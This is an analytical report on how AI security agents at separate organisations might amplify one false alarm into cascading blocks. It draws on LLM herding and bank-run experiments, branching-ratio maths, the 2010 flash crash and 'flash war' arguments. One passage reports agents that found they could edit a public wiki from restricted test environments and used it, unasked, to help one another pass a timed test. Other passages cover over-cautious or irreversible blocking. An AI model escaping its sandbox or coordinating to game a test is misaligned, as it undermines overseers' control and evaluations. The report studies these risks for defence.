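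The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. They followed their signals in 98.5 per cent of decisions when green meant good news and red meant bad, but in 50.8 per cent when the researchers swapped the colours. With the colours swapped, they did the opposite of what the signals implied in a quarter of decisions. A monitoring tool with an unusual colour scheme could conceivably confuse a security agent in a similar way, whereas a fixed rule would apply whatever meaning the programmer had given each colour.

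In *AI and Financial Stability*, Liu, the discussant at an earlier conference, doubted how well the results carry over to real markets. He argued that the human benchmark is old, and that almost all the information available to a trading model is public, so it is unclear what private information it would use. He also suggested that developers might have trained the models not to herd. The objection about private information matters less in security, where a company's own logs are private and usually its best evidence.

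A much larger experiment found strong herding. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted a well-known study of music downloads. They created 168,480 agents from 13 models and showed each one the titles of 48 newly generated songs. The agent picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents couldn't see what others had chosen. The rest saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, with the titles either in random order or with the most popular at the top. The researchers ran each of these two orderings eight times per model, with 720 agents in each run.

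Different songs became popular in different runs. If the counts had no influence, all eight runs would have produced nearly the same favourites. When the songs were listed by popularity, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted the later results better than the songs' own appeal did, for all 13 models. On the study's main measure, the models' recommendations moved away from their independent judgements about four times as far as people's had in the original experiment, and about nine times as far when the order was random. Mistaken favourites were also less likely to lose their lead than they had been among people.

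The comparison with people is loose, because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. Comparisons between the models are more reliable. Models that reason through a problem before answering strayed less than half as far as the others, and herding declined as models' scores on general ability tests rose. When the list was ordered by popularity, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced slightly more predictable results than people had.

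Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Hansen and Lee's traders knew exactly how reliable their signals were and could calculate an answer. The agents choosing songs could not calculate which was best, and an agent that chose four titles from the top of the list never read the lyrics of the other 44. Security work includes both kinds of judgement. A file that matches known malware is a fairly clear signal. But an analyst's agent with thousands of alerts also has to choose which to open, and it may start with those that other companies have already marked as serious.

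More capable models seem to copy one another less, but their mistakes seem to be more alike. If both trends continue, better models would reduce one source of interaction cascades while increasing the risk of common-cause failures. But the two findings come from different tasks, and the models Kim and colleagues tested are now well out of date.

### When one agent's caution harms another

An agent can take part in a cascade even if other agents' opinions don't sway it. In the payments example, the second cloud provider reacts to a surge in its own logs and may not even know about the first provider's block. A model that gives more weight to its private evidence than to other people's opinions, as Hansen and Lee's did, might block that surge with great confidence.

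Experiments on bank runs are closer to this situation, because each agent's action changes the conditions the others face. Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all controlled by the same language model. In each of 12 rounds, the depositors decided whether to withdraw, and the bank could survive if enough of them left their money in. It paid withdrawals first from its cash and then by selling assets at a discount, which left less for everyone else. Depositors could see the bank's overall condition one round late, but could not communicate or see who had withdrawn.

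Fu and colleagues ran this test five times with each of seven models, and the bank failed in 77 per cent of the runs. It failed every time with four of the models and about half the time with the other three. A similar test, in which eight lenders decided whether to demand repayment from a borrower, ended in failure 83 per cent of the time. When the task was to fund a new project, the failure rate was only 23 per cent. Backers who hesitated did no damage and could still join later, whereas each withdrawal from the bank destroyed some value. A security agent that throttles a surge for a minute is more like a hesitant backer than a depositor making a withdrawal, but blocking the surge outright is more like a withdrawal.

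These failure rates are weak evidence of how often real systems would collapse. Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which either outcome was possible, and they did not run the test with people or fixed rules. The method may also have overstated how readily the agents would withdraw. Each depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used it to draw the decision at random. A depositor that gave a probability of only 5 per cent in every round would have a 46 per cent chance of withdrawing at some point in the 12 rounds.

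The failure rate fell from 77 to 26 per cent when depositors could form a coalition, see the other members' positions and bind themselves to stay. These agreements worked when many depositors joined early, before withdrawals had started to cause more withdrawals. Cloud providers could similarly agree to accept a certain amount of one another's failover traffic. But the simulation enforced the depositors' promises for their full term, whereas a provider would want to be able to stop accepting traffic immediately if it turned out to be an attack.

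*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that model-driven traders in simulated stock markets usually kept prices close to what the asset was worth, and seldom produced the booms and crashes that human traders do. This held whether one model controlled all the traders or several models competed. But Hansen and Lee point out that the right price was fairly easy to find, since the agents knew the expected dividends and the interest rate. A cloud provider's agent has no comparable formula for deciding whether a surge in traffic is an attack.

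The direction of feedback also mattered, as it does in the four conditions for a cascade. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in two types of market. In one, a forecast of higher prices tends to push the price down, as when farmers who expect a good price plant more. The models' forecasts quickly settled near the right price. In the other, a forecast of higher prices leads people to buy, which pushes the price up. The price still settled in that market, but more slowly. The models' strategies varied less than people's in this study, and their final results were closer together in the other market experiment.

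That similarity could become a problem when agents need to make different choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market with language models as the customers. It cites an experiment by Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues in which models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing, although people in the same position did differ. If a major cloud provider failed, recovery agents at many companies might likewise choose the same backup, and their combined surge would look more like an attack than several smaller ones would. In the freight simulation, the models agreed strongly on the first day, but whether they kept agreeing depended on how prices, capacity and ratings responded to their choices. A backup provider might similarly spread the load by raising its price or publishing its remaining capacity.

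### Several defenders on one network

Research on automated defence has focused on the contest between attacker and defender. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes a long line of work in which programs for both sides learn by playing against each other. A contest with only one defender can test whether it stops an intruder, but not whether several defenders would interfere with one another.

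CAGE Challenge 4, a public competition in automated network defence, comes closer. Five defending programs each guard part of one simulated network, and they share a score that falls when ordinary users cannot do their work. A defender that blocks legitimate traffic between two parts of the network can lower the whole team's score. The shared score gives each defender a reason not to cut off another's users, but a cloud provider's agent has no such reason to protect a competitor's customers.

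None of these experiments put security agents from many organisations on a shared network. Researchers could test this directly with a simple simulation of several cloud providers, each with an agent that can see only its own provider's logs. They would have the first agent wrongly block a payments company, then count the blocks that follow. They could repeat the test with fixed traffic limits instead of agents to see which amplifies the error more. At present, the comparison between agents and fixed limits rests on analogies with traders, depositors and song lists.

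It is also hard to estimate how often a security agent's first move would be harmful. There are warnings, such as the one relayed by Cawley (2026) in *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves*, but an estimate would require knowing what share of recommended blocks would cut off something harmless, and how serious the result would be. A related figure comes from The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), which reports that security teams' AI-related alerts rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026, and that 94.1 per cent of them were noise, or about 16 harmless alerts for every real risk. An agent would not necessarily act on all 16, since an important part of its job is to dismiss them. But even an agent that correctly dismissed 95 per cent of the noise would act on almost one harmless alert for every real one.

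In most companies, a person would still have to approve the action. In a survey published in Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations*, 14 per cent of security professionals said their team let AI take some remedial actions without approval, and 70 per cent said it could act only with human approval. Darktrace sells AI security products, so its respondents may not be typical, but the company has little obvious reason to understate how much AI acts on its own. The figures also exclude older automated responders, which need no approval.

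Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions slows a chain reaction only if that person has time to think and can see more than the agent does. Someone who receives dozens of requests an hour, each with a plausible explanation from the same model, may approve nearly all of them.

### Shared information, slower decisions and the chance to ask

The documents agents read may influence them as much as the model they use. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song gave trading agents identical price data and varied how many of their background documents were the same. The agents could not communicate. The average correlation between their actions rose from 0.04, or almost none, with no documents in common to 0.41 with all documents in common. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always moved together. Having more documents in common did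 not consistently make the average agent more profitable.

The agents traded against a record of past prices, so they could not set off a crash. The result instead concerns common causes, such as documents that all the agents read. It suggests that a widely used list of threats could make security agents act alike even if their owners chose different models. If the list also includes the agents' own verdicts, one agent's mistake can spread to others, as mistakes have spread when antivirus products copied each other's verdicts. The near-zero correlation between agents that shared no documents is more encouraging, because companies' logs, customers and normal traffic differ much more than the traders' price data did.

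Agents may also find unplanned ways to influence one another. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Albore and Garcia, 2026) describes thousands of AI agents that discovered in June 2026 that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their restricted test environments. They used it to help one another pass a timed test, although nobody had asked them to cooperate and each agent lasted only about an hour. Security agents that can write to shared tickets or threat reports would have a more obvious way to influence one another.

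A language model that reads logs and looks up addresses takes longer to act than a fixed rule. The delay helps if the disturbance ends in the meantime. For example, a router usually finds a new route within a few minutes. But a failover surge lasts as long as the block that caused it, so waiting a minute helps only if the agent uses the time to learn something.

A language model could have an advantage here. A fixed limit of 10,000 requests a second blocks every surge above that level, whatever its cause. An agent could notice that the new traffic comes from shops, find a report that another provider has gone down, and ask that provider's agent whether it has just blocked a payments company. If the other agent truthfully confirmed this, the first could treat the surge as failover traffic and add capacity. None of the experiments tested this. In Fu and colleagues' original bank run, the depositors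 could not ask one another questions. When coalitions let them share information, the depositors also made binding promises, so it is unclear how much the information alone would have helped. An attacker could also send a false explanation, so the agents would need something like the identification system that Lichfield mentions.

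## Estimating how far one false alarm would spread

Nobody has yet counted how often one organisation's defensive action sets off another's, so we have no measurement of how far a false alarm would spread. The spread depends on the branching ratio, R, which is the average number of further actions that one action directly triggers. The arithmetic of such chains is simple, but financial researchers have argued for more than a decade about how to measure R.

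### From one block to many

Suppose a false alarm leads to one wrongful block. That block triggers R further blocks on average, each of those triggers R more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the first block, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

The formula works because everything after the first term is R times the whole sum. If the total is S, then S = 1 + R × S, so S = 1/(1 − R).

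In an invented example, twenty other organisations see the effects of each wrongful block, perhaps as a surge of redirected traffic or a new entry on a shared list. Each has a 0.04 probability of responding with a block of its own. Each block therefore causes an average of R = 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 further blocks, and a false alarm leads to five blocks on average, counting the first. If the probability rises by three-quarters of a percentage point, to 0.0475, R rises to 0.95 and the average number of blocks quadruples to 20.

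At 0.06, R is 1.2. Each step is then larger on average than the one before, so the sum no longer converges. A real chain still ends, because it runs out of organisations that have not yet acted. The simplest estimate of its size assumes a very large network in which any member is equally likely to see any other's block. The number of copies of each block then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of unlikely, independent events.

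Let *q* be the share of members that a large cascade eventually reaches. The average member then receives 1.2 × *q* triggers, and the chance of receiving none is e^(−1.2*q*). So *q* = 1 − e^(−1.2*q*), and *q* is about 0.31. The chance that a false alarm starts a large cascade satisfies the same equation. About 69 per cent of false alarms therefore die out early, while the other 31 per cent each reach about 31 per cent of the network, or roughly 3,100 organisations in a network of 10,000.

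| Chance of copying a block | R | Average number of blocks | Chance of taking off | Share of members reached if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.6 | 2.5 | None | – |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 5 | None | – |
| 0.0475 | 0.95 | 20 | None | – |
| 0.06 | 1.2 | Limited only by the network's size | 31% | 31% |
| 0.08 | 1.6 | Limited only by the network's size | 64% | 64% |

Few false alarms would resemble the average. When R is 0.8, about 45 per cent trigger no further blocks, and the total number of blocks has a standard deviation of 10, twice its mean. A run of harmless false alarms is weak evidence that R is below 1. If R were 1.2, five in a row would still die out about 15 per cent of the time.

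Human review could greatly reduce the spread. If people stop half the copies, R falls from 1.2 to 0.6 and the average false alarm leads to only 2.5 blocks. Stopping just over one copy in six would bring R below 1. Suppose instead that R starts at 0.8 and many organisations adopt agents built on the same language model. If this doubles the chance that one agent copies another's mistake, R rises to 1.6. Stopping half the copies would bring it back to 0.8, but stopping only a quarter would leave it at 1.2. The doubling is an assumption. Experiments have found that different models often make the same mistakes, but they have not measured how much a shared model would raise the chance of a copied block.

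R determines how far a cascade spreads, but its speed also depends on how long each step takes. When R is 1.2, the number of new blocks doubles about every four steps. That takes about 40 seconds if each step takes ten seconds, and about four days if each step takes a day, as it did with the two booksellers' prices.

### Measuring R in markets

Records of price changes do not show which change triggered which, so researchers infer R from the way changes cluster in time. They use the Hawkes model, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, which seismologists also apply to earthquakes and their aftershocks. In this model, some events arrive from outside at a rate μ, and every event temporarily raises the chance of more:

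rate of events at time *t* = μ + the sum of φ(*t* − *t*ᵢ) over all earlier events

Here *t*ᵢ is the time of an earlier event, and the function φ describes how its influence fades. The area under φ is R. The loop between trading volume and the selling program on 6 May 2010 had a similar ratio.

If R is below 1 and outside events arrive at a steady rate, R is also the share of all events that earlier events triggered. If R is 0.8, for example, each outside event leads, directly or indirectly, to an average of four more, so earlier events triggered four out of every five.

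In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted this model to about 24 million changes in the E-mini's mid-price (the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer) from 1998 to 2010. They fitted it over windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that an event's influence fades exponentially. R was about 0.3 until mid-2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They linked the rise to the growth of automated trading.

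They also compared two days in 2010 with similar price falls. On 27 April, when a rating agency downgraded the debt of Greece and Portugal, R hardly changed. During the flash crash it rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. By 2:30 p.m., before the steepest fall, it was already above its usual range. This suggests that R could provide a warning, but one crash is not enough to estimate how many false warnings the method would produce.

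Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, disputed both the trend and the level of R. They fitted their model to the E-mini's price changes over two-month periods and let an event's influence fade much more slowly, so that a change could still trigger others days later. Their estimate of R stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. On this view, the market had been near the threshold all along, and automation had only made its reactions faster.

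To explain the disagreement, they simulated a market in which R was always 1 but reactions became quicker each year. When they applied the earlier method to it in 30-minute windows, R appeared to rise steadily from well below 1. They agreed that short-term triggering had increased.

### Why the time window matters

Suppose each event triggers 0.9 others on average: 0.3 within a minute, 0.3 later the same day and 0.3 over the following weeks. Someone who looks only one minute ahead would estimate R at about 0.3 and count the other triggered events as having outside causes. If traders buy faster computers and the same-day reactions move into the first minute, the estimate doubles to 0.6, although each event still triggers 0.9 others.

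Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, made this dependence easy to see with a simple estimator. They divided the record into equal windows, counted the events in each and calculated

R ≈ 1 − √(mean count / variance of counts)

For independent events at a steady rate, the variance of the event count equals its mean, and R is 0. If the mean is 10 and the variance is 250, R is 0.8. Estimates using a fixed 30-second window reproduced the rise in the E-mini's R. Halving the window every 18 months to match the market's increasing speed made the rise disappear.

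Longer windows capture slow reactions, but they also mix busy days with quiet ones. Filimonov and Sornette (2013) focused on this problem in their reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*. They simulated independent events whose average rate changed each day to match the real E-mini market. No event triggered another, so the true R was 0, but fitting the model over two-month periods gave estimates near 1 for almost the whole 14 years. A standard test of the model's fit did not reveal the error.

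Later work mostly supports the view that R is below 1. Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette (2021), in *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates*, let the rate of outside events vary and found that R was usually well below 1 and depended little on the length of the period studied. Holding that rate constant changed the estimate little over periods of up to two hours, but could raise it by as much as 0.3 over several days. Sornette also took part in the earlier dispute, so this study is not independent evidence. *Hawkes process model with a time-dependent background rate* (2017) estimates R at 0.41 for futures on Japan's Nikkei index after allowing for sudden bursts of trading on economic news.

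This problem may have no complete solution. Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory*, proved that, under fairly general conditions, a finite record is not enough to reliably distinguish very slow triggering from outside events. For security agents, the practical question is narrower. We need to know how many further blocks follow within ten minutes or an hour, before people can intervene, and we could estimate that even if the total R remained uncertain.

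### What security logs would have to record

Security logs could be more informative than price records, because a responder can record why it acted. To estimate R, analysts would need the following from many organisations:

- the exact time of each response action, what it affected and when it ended
- the evidence that led to it, including any shared list or other organisation's verdict
- the type of responder, and whether a person approved the action
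- cases in which an organisation saw the effects of another's action and did nothing

Analysts need the last item to calculate the chance of copying. With complete records, they could count direct triggers without a Hawkes model. If 1,000 blocks directly triggered 800 others, R would be 0.8. Traffic surges would be harder to trace than shared lists. The second cloud provider's logs would show a flood of requests, but only the first provider's logs would show the block that caused it, so someone would have to combine the two.

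Incomplete coverage would make R look too low. If a quarter of organisations, chosen at random, share their logs, analysts will see only about a quarter of the actions that each recorded block triggers, so a true R of 0.8 would look like 0.2. Zhu and colleagues calculated influence scores for antivirus engines that come fairly close to the measurement needed. Adding up one engine's influence on all the others gives a rough R for its verdicts. This estimate is probably too high, because one later verdict can count as a response to several earlier ones.

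Analysts would also have to decide what counts as one action. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, found that about half of the recorded quote changes in the shares studied were brief by-products of combining data from several exchanges. A single price move often appeared as two changes less than a millisecond apart, which the Hawkes model treated as one event triggering another. Models fitted to the raw data showed about three times as much triggering within a second as models fitted to cleaned data. Similarly, if a company blocks one address on 40 firewalls, its logs may contain 40 entries for a single decision, which should be counted as one action rather than as a first block that triggered 39 others.

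Inaccurate times cause a similar error. In one of Filimonov and Sornette's simulations, a data feed released independent events in batches once a second, and the analysis treated their times as accurate to the millisecond. It estimated R at about 0.86, but the true value was 0. An analyst could make the same mistake with logs that arrive in five-minute batches.

### When an attack looks like a cascade

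The most serious source of error is a common cause, such as one attacker targeting many organisations at once. Suppose organisations together normally average 10 blocks an hour, but an attack campaign raises this to 100 in one hour out of ten. Every organisation acts only on its own evidence, so the true R is 0. The average over all hours is 19 blocks and the variance is about 748. Hardiman and Bouchaud's formula then gives an estimated R of 1 − √(19/748), or 0.84. An analyst could conclude that defenders were close to a runaway cascade when they were only responding to the same attacker.

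*Intermittency in firm bankruptcies from register data* (2026) applies the estimator to company failures and first adjusts for the economic cycle, since a recession can bankrupt many firms that have no dealings with one another. Security analysts could make a similar adjustment with decoy servers, which record attacks but do not react to other organisations' blocks. If blocks rise while attacks on the decoys stay constant, copying becomes a more likely explanation. However, Filimonov and Sornette warn that attributing every burst to outside events will push the estimate towards 0 even when some events do trigger others.

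Controlled tests would avoid much of this difficulty. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) measures how individual language-model agents respond to errors, then combines the results to predict how errors spread through a group. Its experiments support using the method to compare how strongly errors spread in different systems. In a simulation of several cloud providers, researchers could multiply the share of agents that block a harmless failover surge by the number of providers a real surge would reach. This would give a first estimate of R that no attacker could distort.

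### Where the simple calculation fails

The invented example gives every organisation 20 observers, but real networks have hubs, such as large cloud providers. Suppose nine organisations in ten each exchange signals with 10 others, while one in ten exchanges signals with 110. The average is still 20, so a copying probability of 0.04 seems to give an R of 0.8. But a block at a small organisation triggers 0.4 others on average, and a block at a hub triggers 4.4. Hubs also see more of other organisations' blocks, because 55 per cent of all connections lead to one. After the first step, the average number of blocks each one triggers is therefore 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.55 × 4.4, or 2.6, so the network could be well above the threshold even though the simple average suggests it is safe. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports the same tendency in teams of language-model agents. Errors reached most members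 quickly in teams that were highly connected or had a central hub, and more slowly in decentralised teams.

False alarms are also unlikely to fool organisations independently. If 20 organisations use the same model, a false alarm may fool either all of them or none. Suppose it fools all 20 in 4 per cent of cases. The first block still triggers 0.8 others on average, but 96 false alarms in 100 trigger nothing and the other four trigger 20 blocks each. The same evidence could then fool the next group of organisations. A small share of false alarms could therefore spread almost everywhere even if the average R were below 1.

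R can also change during a cascade. It may rise as more providers block the traffic, because the remaining providers face a larger surge, or because an agent that ignored a block by one competitor responds to blocks by five. It falls when engineers intervene or few organisations are left to react. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) describes both effects in groups of language-model agents, where claims that attract early activity tend to attract more until limits on the agents' number and capacity stop the growth.

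Evidence from markets is mixed on how much R would rise in a crisis. Filimonov and Sornette found that R rose sharply during the flash crash, but *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) finds that R was about 0.95 in both normal and stressed conditions, and that stress mainly brought more events from outside. Wehrli and colleagues found that R appeared higher at times of day when automated decisions dominated trading and there was little news. If security networks behave similarly, R could be highest at night, when few people are on duty to review the agents' actions. A yearly average of 0.8 could then include hours when R was above 1.

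## Where security networks resemble markets and where they do not

Nobody has measured R for security agents, so earlier failures are still the best guide to how far the comparison with markets carries.

| Case | Shared medium | Trigger | How one responder's action appeared to the next | Why responders acted alike | Speed | What stopped it | Could anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
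| Flash crash, 2010 | Order books and prices | A large automated sale in a weak market (disputed) | Falling prices and missing buyers | Similar safety limits and linked markets | Minutes | Probably a five-second halt, then returning buyers | Partly, by cancelling the most extreme trades |
| Hedge funds, 2007 | Share prices | Probably one or more funds selling quickly | Losses on similar holdings | Similar models and borrowed money | Days | The selling ended | No; funds that had sold missed the rebound |
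| Share halts, 2015 | Prices of shares and funds | Heavy selling at the opening | Missing prices | Common halt rules | Minutes | Prices reappeared and buyers returned | Not for investors who sold near the bottom |
| AWS, 2025 | Amazon's own network and database | Two programs acting in an unlucky order | Failed or late health checks | Dependence on one database | Minutes to hours | Engineers limited new work and switched off failover | Service returned, but customers had lost hours |
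| Route flap damping | Routing messages | One withdrawn route | An unstable route | Router makers' default settings | Minutes | Penalty scores decayed | Routes returned within about an hour |
| Malformed routing messages | Routing messages | One faulty attribute | Withdrawn routes | The same standard and router software | Seconds to minutes | The message stopped circulating and sessions reopened | Routes soon returned |
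| Antivirus verdicts | VirusTotal and shared lists | A false detection | Expert evidence against a file | Copying and shared engines | Hours to months | Retractions, where companies made them | Mostly, by restoring the file |
| November 2026 outages | None found between organisations | Separate faults | No reaction found between organisations | Possibly the same rush to patch | Hours | Engineers repaired each system | Systems recovered, but travellers had missed flights |

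Markets and security networks are most alike in how cascades can spread through them. In the cascades, each responder had evidence of a symptom but not of its cause. Dealers noticed that buyers had gone, routers received repeated changes to a route, and AWS's failover program received late health checks. Their protective responses then removed buyers, routes or servers that others needed.

Market cascades passed easily from one firm to another, but in computing, cascades between organisations were either brief and fairly small, as in routing, or slow, as with antivirus verdicts. The largest computing outages stayed inside one company or had a common cause.

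### The "flash war" argument

Military writers have developed the comparison furthest. In 2015 Velez-Green used the term "flash war" for a conflict that automated weapons escalate before people can intervene. Paul Scharre, who led the team that drafted the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, made a fuller argument in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016).

Scharre starts from Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that if a system's parts interact in complicated ways and one failure quickly causes the next, serious accidents may be rare but are inevitable over a long enough period. Competition makes this worse because rivals hide their algorithms from each other, so nobody can test how they will interact, and each side has a reason to act faster than the other. Stock markets have the same problem, but regulators there can impose trading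 halts. Scharre argues that nobody can call a "time out" in a war, a point he repeated in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018).

Scharre's evidence that people can stop a chain of errors comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Operators made mistakes in both cases but could halt the system afterwards. Scharre argues that a fully automatic version could have kept firing. He adds that every copy of a program can make the same mistake in the same way, which different people rarely do. The case supports him only in part, because the army put its Patriots on standby after the first loss and still shot down another plane nine days later.

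Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) extends the argument to hacking back, in which a victim counterattacks the computers that seem to be attacking it. Attackers often work through hijacked machines, so a counterattack can draw in bystanders. Scharre warned that automated hacking back could start a "flash cyberwar", but he described it as theoretical and knew of no public example. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, told him that machines could make such decisions in narrow defensive cases where "all of the people who are coming at you are bad guys". That may be true of missiles flying towards a ship, but most of the senders in a surge of traffic at a cloud provider may be shoppers.

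Ordinary defensive actions are also less likely than counterattacks to keep a conflict going. When two countries retaliate by hacking each other, each attack gives the other a new reason to strike. But if a retailer and its supplier block each other, the traffic between them stops and neither has much left to react to. For blocking to spread further, a third party usually has to receive the diverted traffic or find the block on a shared list.

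Unrelated companies can also check facts with each other, and they have more reason than enemies to believe the answers. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Scharre points out in his CNAS report that the Soviets could have used the hotline to ask the Americans, but the answer would have been worthless because the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one. A cloud provider that asks a competitor whether it has just blocked a payments company can put more trust in the answer, because the competitor has little to gain by lying.

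### Would anyone automate so recklessly?

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), which concerns nuclear weapons, sets out arguments on both sides. The sceptics' main point is that militaries may not automate as rashly as the warnings assume, because they want their systems to work, test new ones strictly and dislike giving up control of their most dangerous weapons. Faster detection of a missile launch could also give leaders more time to think.

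Horowitz concludes that no evidence yet settles the dispute. He expects the danger to change over time, because people often trust a new technology too much at first and may later trust it too little.

The argument that owners want their systems to work is weaker for companies than for nuclear forces. An accidental launch would be a disaster for the country responsible, but a cloud provider that wrongly blocks a surge in traffic loses some sales, while the shops and their customers bear most of the harm. The dealers' safety limits in 2010 protected the dealers, and a security agent can likewise pass every test its owner cares about and still cause trouble for others. Horowitz's warning about early overconfidence applies more directly, since most security agents are new.

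Language models might also handle unusual situations better than older automation. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre said that an automated system in Petrov's position would have done what its programmers had told it to do. The host, Luisa Rodriguez, wondered whether developers could train language models to be cautious more flexibly. But while the cautious choice for Petrov was not to report an attack, blocking often looks like the cautious choice for a security agent. Training agents to be generally cautious could therefore make a cascade more likely.

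### One price and many partial views

The essay on Schneier on Security describes a hypothetical event like a flash crash across "all networked systems in the world", but no single number links those systems the way a price links the participants in a market.

Anyone watching the E-mini futures contract during the flash crash could see it fall, whereas most companies' security agents would never notice another company's false alarm. This difference matters because a shared signal makes programs act together. Suppose 100 programs each wrongly sell or block 5 per cent of the time. If they all react to the same misleading signal, all 100 make the mistake together 5 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, an average of five programs act wrongly at a time, and the chance that 15 or more do is about one in 7,000.

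*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* suggests how much a common signal can worsen a crash. In its simulated market, 400 agents sold as prices fell, as a tested language model had done. They deepened a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent, without any attacker. The same agents might do much less damage if each could see only its own company's logs.

Markets do not always give everyone the same information. Some traders saw stale prices in 2010, and many prices were missing in 2015. Security agents can receive the same signal if they use the same threat list or login provider.

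Partial evidence also makes a mistake harder to correct. In a market, a price that is obviously too low attracts buyers who hope to profit. A cloud provider has no similar incentive to accept traffic from a payments company that looks like an attacker, because it would earn only its ordinary fee and risk an outage if the traffic turned out to be hostile. Security agents are less likely than traders to make the same mistake at the same time, but a mistaken block could last longer than a mistaken price.

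### Damage that nobody can reverse

The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of 6 May 2010 after the market closed. Some of the harm from a chain reaction among security agents could not be reversed in this way, for example if an emergency call never reached an ambulance service.

Response actions vary in how easily a company can reverse them. An engineer can lift a block in seconds. Replacing a revoked key may take hours, because staff have to find every program that used it. Wiping a machine can destroy the only copy of some data, along with the evidence of how an intruder got in. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites Knack and Burke, who found that irreversible actions by defensive agents need explicit limits on who may authorise them. They also called for auditable records and clear procedures for passing decisions to a person.

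A list of irreversible actions would not be enough, because a reversible action can have an irreversible effect. Suppose an agent blocks a hospital's telephone system for five minutes. Patients who called during that time would not have got through, and lifting the block would not change that. The agent would need to know what depends on the system as well as whether it can undo the block.

Financial losses can be permanent too. An investor who sold a share at half its earlier price during the flash crash had no right to have the trade cancelled, because the price had not moved far enough. But compensation can make up for lost money better than it can for a missed emergency. Irreversibility makes each step of a cascade more harmful, though it does not make the cascade spread further. A security cascade the size of the flash crash could therefore probably do more harm than the crash did.

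### Pausing a defence

Halting a market for five minutes is roughly safe because most investors can wait to trade, but if a company halts its defences for five minutes, an intruder who is already inside can keep working. A security network also faces an intelligent opponent, who may cause false alarms on purpose. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) reports that such an opponent may also turn defensive AI agents against their users.

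Defenders could avoid some of this risk by freezing automated responses instead of switching them off. Agents would keep monitoring the network, and existing blocks would stay in place, but a person would have to approve any new block on outside customers. During the E-mini's halt, traders could similarly still change their orders while no trades went through. A freeze would stop the cascade from growing, but people would still have to find and lift the mistaken blocks.

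An exchange can stop all trading in the E-mini because every trade passes through its computers. No organisation has that control over unrelated companies' agents, so it is less clear who could order a freeze. Reid and colleagues find that controls become harder for an organisation to apply as its agents deal with more outsiders.

Several writers have nevertheless proposed circuit breakers, automatic halts like those in stock markets. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants military leaders to learn from financial regulators' response to the flash crash. Wilson and Donnelly, in *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare* (2026), propose "algorithmic circuit breakers" and warn that defensive AI could cause cascading failures by overreacting to harmless events. Their paper relies heavily on security vendors' publications and gives no example of such a cascade. A company could install a circuit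 breaker on its own agents, but if hundreds of companies did so separately, their circuit breakers could interfere with one another, as separate safeguards did in August 2015.

The makers of widely used security agents come closest to having an exchange's power to halt trading. A company that supplies agents to 5,000 organisations could build in a way to freeze them all at once. It could not freeze other makers' agents, and a mistaken freeze would be a common-cause failure, weakening the defences of all 5,000 organisations at the same time.

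### What the record of outages can settle

Sceptics can point to large security outages that did not need a chain reaction between organisations, including the CrowdStrike update, the closed routing sessions and most of the November 2026 failures. Caton himself recalled an older warning from Geer and others that relying on a single dominant operating system was inherently dangerous. If shared causes remain the bigger problem, companies would gain more from testing updates and using several suppliers than from guarding against cascades.

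Supporters of the comparison can reply that protective actions spread the harm when dealers paused trading in 2010, as they did in network routing and in AWS's health checks. Of the three, routing is the best evidence that this could happen among security agents at unrelated companies, because nobody controlled all the networks.

Cascades in internet routing can also go unrecognised for years. Mao and colleagues presented evidence of route flap damping's side effects nine years after the technique was invented. Each operator had records of only part of the process. Outages caused by security agents could go unrecognised for the same reason, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that none occur. But the internet kept working during those nine years, so the history of damping gives more reason to expect many small, unexplained outages than a sudden collapse.

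Organisational boundaries give sceptics a stronger argument. Most response actions, such as isolating an employee's laptop, have no effect that outsiders could detect. Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 actions are visible outside the organisation, and each of these triggers two more elsewhere. Averaged over all 1,000 actions, R is only 0.1. However, the triggered actions may themselves be visible, as blocks on outside traffic usually are. Each would then trigger two more, so R within the chain would be 2. Boundaries may therefore prevent most cascades from starting but do little to limit any that start.

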